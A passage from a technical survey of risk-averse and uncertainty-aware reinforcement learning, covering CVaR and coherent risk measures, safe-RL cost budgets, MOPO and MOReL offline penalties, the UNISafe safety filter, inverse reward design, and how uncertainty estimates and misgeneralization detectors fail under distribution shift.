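| Exponential utility, β = −0.0005 | 49.975 | 49.976 | Y | No, fails homogeneity |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 49.5 | −9.3 | X | No, fails homogeneity |
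| VaR, 1% | 40 | 50.09 | Y | No |
| CVaR, 1% | 40 | 41.1 | Y | Yes |
| CVaR, 0.1% | 40 | −39.9 | X | Yes |
| Worst return | 40 | −849.91 | X | Yes |

Coherence rules out inconsistent rankings, but it doesn't make a measure sensitive to disasters. Expected return meets all four conditions for coherence, yet it rates X and Y as equal. Exponential utility with β = −0.01 is not coherent, but it penalizes Y much more heavily than CVaR at 1% does.

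### Experiments that count violations

Muni and colleagues tested their method on a robot crossing a grid with craters. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a crater carries a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They ran 10,000 episodes per policy, for values of α from 1 (no caution) down to 0.01, and counted crater entries as well as returns. Entries became less frequent as α fell. At an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, the agent switched from a corridor along the bottom of the map to a longer, safer route. CVaR reduced the damage here because the reward included a penalty for it.

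Other researchers keep the damage out of the reward and record it as a separate cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that works this way. In its navigation tasks the cost counts violations such as entering a hazard, and in its running tasks it counts the steps on which the robot breaks a speed limit. The budget is 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Most methods only keep the average cost within the budget. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in ten others meets that requirement, because its average cost is 10.

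Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard methods on three navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On one task, one method had an acceptable average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the same task, including some based on CVaR. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130.

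They then trained agents with a method that predicts the distribution of future costs and penalizes the average of the worst quarter of those costs. The table compares this method with a standard one that limits the average cost.

| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | Tail penalty | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | Limit on average cost | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
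| Ant (running) | Tail penalty | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ant (running) | Limit on average cost | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | Tail penalty | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | Limit on average cost | −2.6 | 45 | 245 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | Tail penalty | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | Limit on average cost | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

The tail penalty kept the worst tenth within the budget in every training run on three of the four running tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. The tail measure may not be the reason for the successes, because agents were also safe in every run on the two running tasks where Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with the average predicted cost and changed nothing else.

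Their explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both. A better risk measure helps an agent choose among the behaviors it can find, but in these navigation tasks the agent hadn't found one that was reliably safe and successful.

Evaluations of this size would also miss Y's disaster. With 100 episodes, there is a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, and the estimated CVaR would then be 50.09 at every α. Even 10,000 episodes would miss it 37% of the time.

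Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, demonstrated this problem with a simulated car. A short route across three hazardous cells ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, and a longer route is safe. The agent plans from a fixed set of records that may contain few observations of the hazardous cells. One agent minimized the CVaR of its losses using its best estimate of the crash probability. When the records contained no crash, that estimate was zero, so the agent drove into the hazardous cells.

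Löhr and colleagues' own agent plans for the highest crash probability that fits the records reasonably well. For example, if it accepted every probability with at least 5% of the best estimate's likelihood, it would plan for a 26% chance of a crash after ten crossings without one. The agent never crashed, however few observations it had.

### Harm that never reaches the return

Suppose the loss of 900 in policy Y represents an injury to a bystander, and the designer left it out of the reward. Y then returns 50.09 in every episode. Its variance, semivariance and Gini deviation are all zero, and its exponential utility for any β, its CVaR for any α and its worst return are all 50.09. Y now has a higher mean than X and looks safer by every measure in the table above, but it still injures people as often as before.

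This follows from a property called law invariance, which Luo, Pan and colleagues list among the basic properties of risk measures. Two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same score, so no function of the return alone can distinguish a policy that injures people from a harmless one with the same returns. Similarly, no choice of ψ could make the agent in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank task take overflows into account.

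Tetteh and Fleming apply the same measures to a separate cost, which avoids this problem only for damage that somebody has included in the cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trained Safety-Gymnasium robots with a risk-averse limit on their speed instead of the benchmark's safety cost. This could work because the designers already knew that speed was the danger.

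## Avoiding actions whose consequences the agent does not know

A speed limit protects against a danger the designers know about. To guard against dangers they haven't foreseen, they can keep the agent away from actions whose consequences the agent can't predict, on the assumption that these might be harmful. The agent then needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty and a rule for using it. It can subtract the uncertainty from the reward, plan for an outcome near the worst it considers possible, or reject any action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

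### Estimating ignorance

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, train several neural networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. The networks' predictions differ more where data are scarce. Kahn and colleagues combine this with dropout, which switches off random units in a network so that each pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different network. Dropout takes less computation than training more networks, but it underestimates the uncertainty.

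A Bayesian agent instead starts with a belief about how its surroundings might work and updates that belief after each observation. Suppose the delivery robot starts by treating every slip probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The standard deviation of this belief measures the robot's epistemic uncertainty.

| Experience | Estimated chance of a slip | Standard deviation of the belief |
|---|---|---|
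| None | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 crossings, 1 slip | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 crossings, 100 slips | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The agent's uncertainty nearly disappears, although the outcome of each crossing is still random. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) uses a version of this belief that covers any number of possible next states. It works well in small environments, but exact Bayesian updates are rarely possible with large neural networks.

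Evidential methods estimate uncertainty with one network and one calculation per decision, which helps a robot that has to react quickly. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses an evidential network to predict the risk of a safety violation. The network outputs a prediction and three other numbers, ν, α and β, and the epistemic variance is β / (ν(α − 1)). Here β / (α − 1) is the estimated noise, and ν acts like a count of supporting observations. If the noise is 4, the epistemic variance is 4 when ν = 1 and 0.04 when ν = 100. The network learns what value of ν to output rather than counting observations, and training penalizes it for a high ν where its prediction was far off.

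### Learning from records without trusting the model

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded data, such as driving logs. The agent can learn a model of its surroundings from this data and practice in it. However, it tends to favor actions for which the model's predictions are too favorable, and it can't discover the mistake by trying those actions in the real environment.

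Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, penalize the agent for relying on doubtful predictions. Their method works as follows:

1. Train several models on the records. Given a state and an action, each predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and use the models to imagine a few steps under the current policy.
3. Replace the predicted reward r at each imagined step with r − λu, where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts and λ is the penalty weight.
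4. Improve the policy using both the recorded and the imagined steps, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose an agent scores each action by its predicted reward minus λ times its uncertainty. A familiar action has a predicted reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the agent chooses the unfamiliar action, which scores 2.25 against 1.95. With λ = 1, it chooses the familiar one, which scores 1.9 against 1.5.

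Yu and colleagues prove that, if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is a lower bound on its real return. Subtracting uncertainty then means planning with a pessimistic bound. But the λ needed for this guarantee can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the version of the theorem with the mildest assumptions requires λ = 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ by hand, and they acknowledge that the u they use in practice has no guarantee either.

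MOPO's u is also not quite epistemic uncertainty. MOPO uses the standard deviations that its models predict, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview of the field, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement. Kahn and colleagues had warned that a network trained to predict its own variance learns the noise in the data, not its epistemic uncertainty. Taking the largest of several predictions may capture some epistemic uncertainty, but the penalty also falls on actions whose outcomes are random but well understood.

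Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement between models to block actions. They measure the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state. If it exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown, and in the simulation used for training it leads to a state called HALT, which carries a large penalty and has no exit. The real robot has no HALT state, but training with this penalty discourages the policy from taking unknown actions. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a threshold because it lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

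The table shows some of both methods' scores on simulated running robots, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The mixed data cover a policy's training from the start until it reaches a set level of performance. The medium-expert data combine an expert's episodes with those of a weaker or random policy.

| Robot and data | Copying the data | Model without penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
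|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |

MOPO scored higher than the same kind of method without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception is Hopper with medium-expert data, where copying the recorded behavior scored nearly five times as much as MOPO. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often can't recover expert performance even when the data contain it. MOReL averaged 64.4 over the 12 datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO, but the two methods differ in more than their uncertainty estimates, so the gap doesn't show which estimate is better.

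An agent trained with the penalty can still go beyond the behaviour in the records. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the agent had to jump as well. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that penalties of this type detect well where the model is wrong, but detect less accurately where it is far from its data. This is fine if the goal is a high return, since a model can be right even far from its data.

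The penalty's weight still has to be tuned. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to recorded data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A weight of 1.0 worked best. At 0.5 or less, the policy exploited the model's errors, and at 2.0 or more, it became overly conservative.

### Five models and two actions

All these results are scores. In both methods, the uncertainty is about what will happen next, not how bad it will be. Five models might all predict that a drone won't hit anything but differ on which way a curtain will blow, and MOReL would count that case as unknown. If they all predicted that the drone would hit somebody, MOReL would count the case as known, and only the reward could then keep the drone away from the person.

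To see what difference this makes, suppose instead that five models predict the cost of two actions, where cost measures damage.

| Action | Predicted costs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.26 |

An agent that minimizes uncertainty picks A, because the models' predictions for A are close together. An agent that blocks every action with a standard deviation above 0.5 also picks A. But even the highest cost predicted for B is less than half the cost of A. An agent that compares the mean plus two standard deviations of the predicted costs picks B.

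The agent that picks A treats uncertainty itself as danger, while the agent that picks B counts uncertainty against an action only when it is uncertain how dangerous the action is. The second agent would still avoid B if just one model predicted a serious accident. If the predictions for B were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, their mean would be 2 and their standard deviation 4, so B would score 10 and the agent would choose A.

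The two agents differ partly in degree. With the original predictions, the second agent also switches to A if it adds more than about 6.3 standard deviations, so a large enough penalty turns a bound on cost into avoidance of uncertainty. The bound also requires someone to have defined the cost. If all five models make the same mistake, neither agent detects it, which is a particular concern in unfamiliar conditions.

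### A drone that slows down when unsure

Kahn and colleagues applied their uncertainty estimate directly to the danger, which in their work is collision. Their robots learn to avoid obstacles using a camera, and they have to collide with things to learn. The method aims to make those collisions gentle.

Several networks each receive the camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and each outputs a score. The robot averages the scores, adds λ times their standard deviation, and uses a logistic function to convert the result into a probability of collision. An average of −3 alone corresponds to a 5% chance of collision. If the standard deviation is 2 and λ = 1, the score rises to −1 and the robot plans for a 27% chance. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, it plans for 6%.

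The robot then multiplies this probability by the square of its speed and a constant to get a collision penalty, and adds a penalty for missing its target speed. It compares a fixed set of possible movements, carries out the first step of the one with the lowest total, and plans again. Halving the speed cuts the collision penalty to a quarter, so the robot slows down when its prediction is uncertain and can go fast when it predicts with high confidence that the way is clear.

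In simulation, a drone that ignored its uncertainty came close to its target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Drones that took uncertainty into account crashed at lower speeds. Kahn and colleagues tested whether any extra caution would work as well by replacing the uncertainty estimate, a standard deviation, with a constant, which made the drone equally cautious everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made it no safer and reduced its performance, and 100 made it much safer but far too slow, so the estimate evidently helped by making the drone cautious in the right places.

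A real drone with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions than one with λ = 0, though it took longer to approach its target speed. A small car with λ = 1 had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second and drove about as well as before. The 13% figure comes from only two training runs per setting. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot with overly pessimistic estimates will be "perpetually scared".

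### Blocking unfamiliar actions as well as known failures

Slowing down doesn't always prevent damage when a robot handles fragile objects. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Such a model can be badly wrong about accidents that its training data doesn't include. In one test, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

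UNISafe is built and used in five steps:

1. A classifier learns to recognize known failures, such as a toppled block, from labeled examples.
2. An ensemble predicts the next internal state, with each member giving a full probability distribution. The uncertainty is the entropy (spread) of the combined distribution minus the members' average entropy. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the result is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random.
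3. Recorded trajectories that the model didn't train on set the threshold. With 99 of them and a 5% tolerance for false alarms, Seo and colleagues would give each trajectory a score near the top of its uncertainty values and use the 95th-lowest score.
4. The filter treats both known failures and states above the threshold as forbidden. Practising inside the world model, it learns how close the robot will come to a forbidden state even if it acts as safely as possible from then on, and it learns a fallback policy that keeps away from such states.
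5. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the result is too close to a forbidden state, the fallback policy acts instead.

The threshold limits how often the filter misclassifies familiar situations as unfamiliar. It gives no guarantee that the filter will catch the unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

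| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Blocking both known failures and unfamiliar states prevented more accidents than blocking either alone, though the version that blocked only unfamiliar states also had less data because it learned only from successful attempts. When the uncertainty estimate also included randomness, the failure rate fell by a further two points, but more than a quarter of the attempts ran out of time.

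The team also replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over a real Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that guards only against known failures. Seo and colleagues point out that the robot must start in a safe, familiar state, and that the world model can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar.

### Uncertainty about the reward itself

In each of these methods, someone has to specify what counts as damage, through either the reward or a set of labels. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the case where the designer leaves some damage out. The robot in the paper treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as final.

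"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. Suppose a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior in training, so the robot should consider them about equally likely to be what the designer wants, whichever one the designer wrote down. The robot samples a set of possible rewards according to their probability and picks the path with the best worst-case result across the set.

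For example, say each square of dirt gives a reward of −1, and the robot can either cross two squares of dirt and one of lava or take a detour over five squares of dirt. Its samples put the reward for lava at −5, 0 and 5, which average 0. The direct path therefore has an expected reward of −2 and the detour −5. An agent that maximizes expected reward drives into the lava, because averaging discards the uncertainty. In the worst case the direct path has a reward of −7, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

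Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Their robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings, but all the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target.

This approach can prevent harm that the reward leaves out, which no risk measure applied to the return can do. But the robot must be able to tell lava from dirt, and the rewards it considers must include one that penalizes lava. The robot also avoids anything else that was absent from training, even good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that the robot will need to ask the designer, who then acts as a mentor.

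Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot measures every reward relative to a default action, it chooses a different action only when that action is at least as good as the default under every sampled reward. Standing still may be a good default for a delivery robot, but not for one on a railway crossing. In the experiments, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training.

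A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the cautious policy as one that chooses actions whose possible rewards have low variance, and lists worst-case planning as one way to compute it. However, worst-case planning doesn't always choose the action with the lowest variance. If every sampled reward function gives an action −5, its variance is zero, but a worst-case planner will prefer any action whose reward can't fall below −4.

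### Pessimism about the policy

An agent can also be unsure about its own policy, because it has set the policy's parameters using limited experience. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes each policy update pessimistic about this uncertainty, for an agent learning to balance reward against a separate safety cost. Before each update, the agent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes performance worse and works out which change would help most from there. It then applies that change to the original parameters.

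Mani and colleagues analyze a simple policy that picks actions from a bell curve. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, a typical shift makes the update about 30% larger if the action turned out badly and 24% smaller if it turned out well. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, the update changes by only 1% either way. This is again uncertainty about danger, because rarity gives an action more weight if it was harmful and less if it was good.

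Adding SHAPO to four existing methods improved safety, performance or both on two navigation tasks with hazards and two running tasks where every fall counts as a failure. It also made episodes with very high costs less common. Applying the same kind of shift only to the value estimates didn't make exploration safer and could increase the cost.

The shift tracks epistemic uncertainty less closely than the theory suggests. Uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but Mani and colleagues usually keep the size of the shift fixed. In their theory, a shift that represents the worst 5% of plausible policies after about 270 independent samples represents the worst 0.08% after 1,000. They acknowledge that the agent therefore becomes more pessimistic as it learns. A version whose shifts shrink over time also beat the ordinary methods.

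### Seeking the same uncertainty

Ma and Lee's EUBRL turns the sign around and rewards the agent for epistemic uncertainty:

reward = (1 − p) · r + p · u

Here r is the agent's current estimate of the ordinary reward, u is its epistemic uncertainty about the action, and p is u divided by the maximum value of u. The agent mostly pursues uncertainty when it is unsure and reward when it is confident.

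EUBRL explores well. On Chain, a standard five-state test, it collected 3,473 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 3,078 for a similar Bayesian agent without the bonus. On Loop, where the agent must find the better of two circuits, it collected 395 points and the other agent collected 233. EUBRL can fail if it starts out confident in a wrong belief, because it may then keep choosing a worse option and have too little incentive to test the better one.

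The formula would be dangerous near a stairwell. Suppose u is 1/√n after n tries, its maximum is 1, and a fall has a reward of −1. After one fall, p is 1 and the action scores 1, since the agent gives no weight yet to what it has learned. After two falls it scores 0.21, and only after the third does the score drop below zero. (Ma and Lee's theory assumes rewards are never negative, so it doesn't cover this case.)

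Seeking uncertainty makes sense when the agent can learn from the result and a mistake does little harm, as in a game or a simulator. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with simulated robot arms that learn what a person wants from comparisons between pairs of attempts. The agent favors uncertain plans only while it can still ask for comparisons, then switches to the policy it has learned.

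Penalizing uncertainty makes sense in offline learning, where the agent can't correct its mistakes by gathering more data. It also makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, as long as unfamiliar actions are more dangerous than familiar ones and the agent has a safe alternative. García and Fernández assume an extreme version of the condition about unfamiliar actions, in which every error state is unknown. If the designer can define the damage, penalizing a pessimistic estimate of it is better than penalizing uncertainty alone, because it doesn't lead the agent to prefer a harm it can predict.

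The same robot may need to avoid uncertainty at some times and seek it at others. UNISafe blocks uncertain actions while the robot is in use, but Seo and colleagues suggest rewarding uncertainty, under safe exploration strategies, while the robot gathers more data for its world model. With a better-trained model, UNISafe would block fewer harmless actions.

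## Uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

UNISafe learns what counts as familiar from recorded data. Ensembles, variance estimators and controllability scores also depend on the agent's past experience. All of them can fail under distribution shift, when the agent faces situations that differ from those in its training. For example, the old estimates may no longer apply after somebody spills water, a wheel comes loose or a coin moves.

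### Hazards missing from training

The variance of the return and the average size of the TD error summarize the agent's past experience, so even perfect estimates of both can provide no information about a hazard the agent has never encountered.

Suppose the delivery robot trained while its whole floor was dry. The shortcut gave a return of 0.9 every time, so the variance and the TD errors settled at 0. Then the middle square gets wet, and the robot slides into the stairwell on one crossing in ten. The true variance is now 0.0729, but the robot's estimate is still 0. There is a 59% chance that the first five crossings go well and leave that estimate unchanged. The first large TD error, −1, occurs only once the robot is already falling.

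Learning the whole distribution of returns doesn't help, because that distribution also comes from training. It can be unreliable even without a shift. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of distributional reinforcement learning, cites earlier proofs that a common learning rule can converge to the wrong distribution.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests safety filters on a hazard missing from training. A simulated car had to avoid obstacles, and its world model had learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One filter, ACoFi, uses a quantity related to the TD error. It compares the safety it predicted for an action with a new estimate one step later, and becomes more cautious if the prediction was too high.

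After the car entered the slippery zone, this gap stayed at zero for several steps. The value function was trained inside the world model, so its predictions agreed with each other even though they didn't match the road. ACoFi didn't become more cautious, and the car hit an obstacle.

### Confidence far from the data

Ensemble disagreement measures how far the models' predictions are from each other, which can be very different from how far they are from the truth. Suppose five models predict that a car will move 9.9, 10, 10, 10 and 10.1 centimeters, but it moves 15 on a slippery surface. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.06 centimeters, but their average is off by 5 centimeters.

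Training each model on its own resample of the data doesn't solve this, because every resample of drives on a dry road contains only dry roads. Models with the same architecture also tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways, so they can all make the same mistake. In Cao and Bansal's test, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside.

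Earlier work on classifiers had found that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable under distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, the classifiers became less accurate and less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, but they also got worse. In a smaller test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify images from an unrelated collection. With most methods, the networks were highly confident, although none of the available answers was correct.

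A reinforcement learning agent may plan many steps ahead in a learned model, so errors can grow along the way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model used by Dreamer, an agent that learns from images. They trained the model on four simulated tasks and had it predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

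When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among five predictors was high at first but quickly fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues found evidence that the imagined states drift toward regions that the training data cover well, where the predictors give similar outputs. The model also overestimated the rewards. Because disagreement falls early, an agent that subtracts it from its imagined reward would incur most of the penalty in the first few steps, before the largest errors.

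Berger and colleagues also looked at an ensemble that predicts physical quantities directly instead of an internal state learned from images. From an unfamiliar starting point, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, as it should.

Disagreement can rank errors well even when its size is badly wrong. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released world model behind the MOPO-style penalty for ANYmal D, the four-legged robot. Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means a perfect ordering. If the spread had matched the errors, about 68% of them would have fallen within one standard deviation, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

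Singh gives two reasons why the spread is too small:

- **Shared parts:** 89% of each model's parameters are identical to those of the other four. The models are small branches on a common network, so they can't disagree about anything the common part misses.
- **Shared predictions:** After each step, all five models continue from their average prediction, so differences between them don't build up.

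A larger penalty weight could correct the spread if it were always too small by the same factor, but the necessary factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. The spread was too small even though Singh's test included no new kind of situation, since all the data came from one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on the robot's behavior is unknown.

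SEVI uses evidential networks to predict safety violations, but evidential models were among the worst in *probly* (2026), which compared methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### The coin at the end of the level

The car's model was wrong about how the car would move. An agent can also move competently in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

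Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a designer trains five such agents and they all learn to go right. When the coin moves, all five still go right, so their disagreement is zero. They would disagree only if some had learned a different goal, but a bias in the learning method can lead them all to the same one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. An ensemble with the same preference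 for color over shape would mostly agree on the gem.

The agent's value estimates did not reveal the problem either. Langosco and colleagues compared them on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy and the value function had also learned different goals, both of them wrong. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

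Scores can hide the problem, because an agent may run into the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline that ignores the coin got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether uncertainty can reveal that the coin has moved. Whenever a detector raises an alarm, an expert policy chooses the next action. The paper compares the detectors at equal alarm rates over 1,000 levels.

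Five detectors measured how undecided the agent was between actions. They rarely raised an alarm near the coin and did so most often at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. A TD error would also appear there, because the agent predicts a reward at the wall and receives none. Two more detectors used Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around the training observations and flags anything outside it. One took the raw image as input and the other the agent's internal features.

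Alarms at random times did significantly better than the five action-based detectors and about as well as the two Deep SVDD detectors. Random alarms probably helped because some came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find out what the detectors were missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more detectors directly on the test levels, which a designer normally can't do. The one given the image raised an alarm on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never without it. The one given only the agent's internal features raised an alarm on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed to recognize the coin, so a detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

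The weakness also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when an expert should take over, across 19 environments. No method performed best in more than three environments, and random alarms again beat more sophisticated methods in several.

A designer can sometimes find a wrong goal by inspecting the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent would have trouble if they moved, and tests confirmed that it got stuck. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a loss of capability, not competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Other policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have read the problem from their weights.

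### False alarms

A detector can also react to changes that don't affect safety. Repainting a corridor makes every camera image unfamiliar, but the robot can drive there as safely as before.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in familiar conditions. The designer sets the threshold at 1.64, so 5% of familiar situations cause an alarm. New paint adds 2 to every score, while a slippery floor, which looks almost normal, adds 1. The detector then raises an alarm in 64% of the harmless situations with new paint but in only 26% of the dangerous ones on the slippery floor. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous situations.

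Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe, which had failed to react to the slippery zone, reacted too often on another task. A simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers delayed the camera images or changed the length of the world model's time steps. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters under these shifts, but it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to its fallback policy, so the arm often stalled and left the task unfinished.

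Cao and Bansal suspect that the task's complexity makes ensemble disagreement more likely. They also point out that the arm can try again after stalling but can't undo breaking a vase. Their shifts disrupted the model's predictions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a harmless change in appearance.

Danesh and colleagues found that simple measures of the agent's indecision beat Deep SVDD in 10 of their 19 environments. They suggest that simple measures are often enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behavior rather than how things look. Neither kind of measure tests whether the change is dangerous.

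### The Epistemic Trap

Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that the problem is worse when an agent is uncertain about both its state and its dynamics. In their example, a robot drifts off course because of a loose wheel it doesn't know about. It might be wrong about where it is (the state) or how it moves (the dynamics). It needs to know how its wheels behave to work out its position, but it needs to know its position to diagnose the wheels.

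Waiting may not resolve this, because both explanations can fit everything the robot observes. Banerjee and Goan conclude that it should sometimes act to find out, for example by shifting its weight to test each wheel. They propose that the agent maximize

task reward + α × information about the dynamics − λ × risk

where α rises as the two uncertainties become more closely linked. At the same time, the agent's safety limits would tighten.

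The experiment tested a simulated two-legged walker that had been trained under normal conditions. Some tests hid some of its sensor readings, others changed its dynamics by delaying its actions or making its torso heavier, and others did both. In one severe case, hiding sensor readings reduced performance by 19% and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%. If these losses simply added up, the combined loss would have been 46%, but it was 77%.

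That case is not typical. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. The share was roughly 23% with delayed actions and 9% without.

These results support the claim that the two problems sometimes do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A walker can recover from a small disturbance and fall after a larger one, so two tolerable disturbances can together cause a fall even if the agent isn't confused about its state or dynamics.

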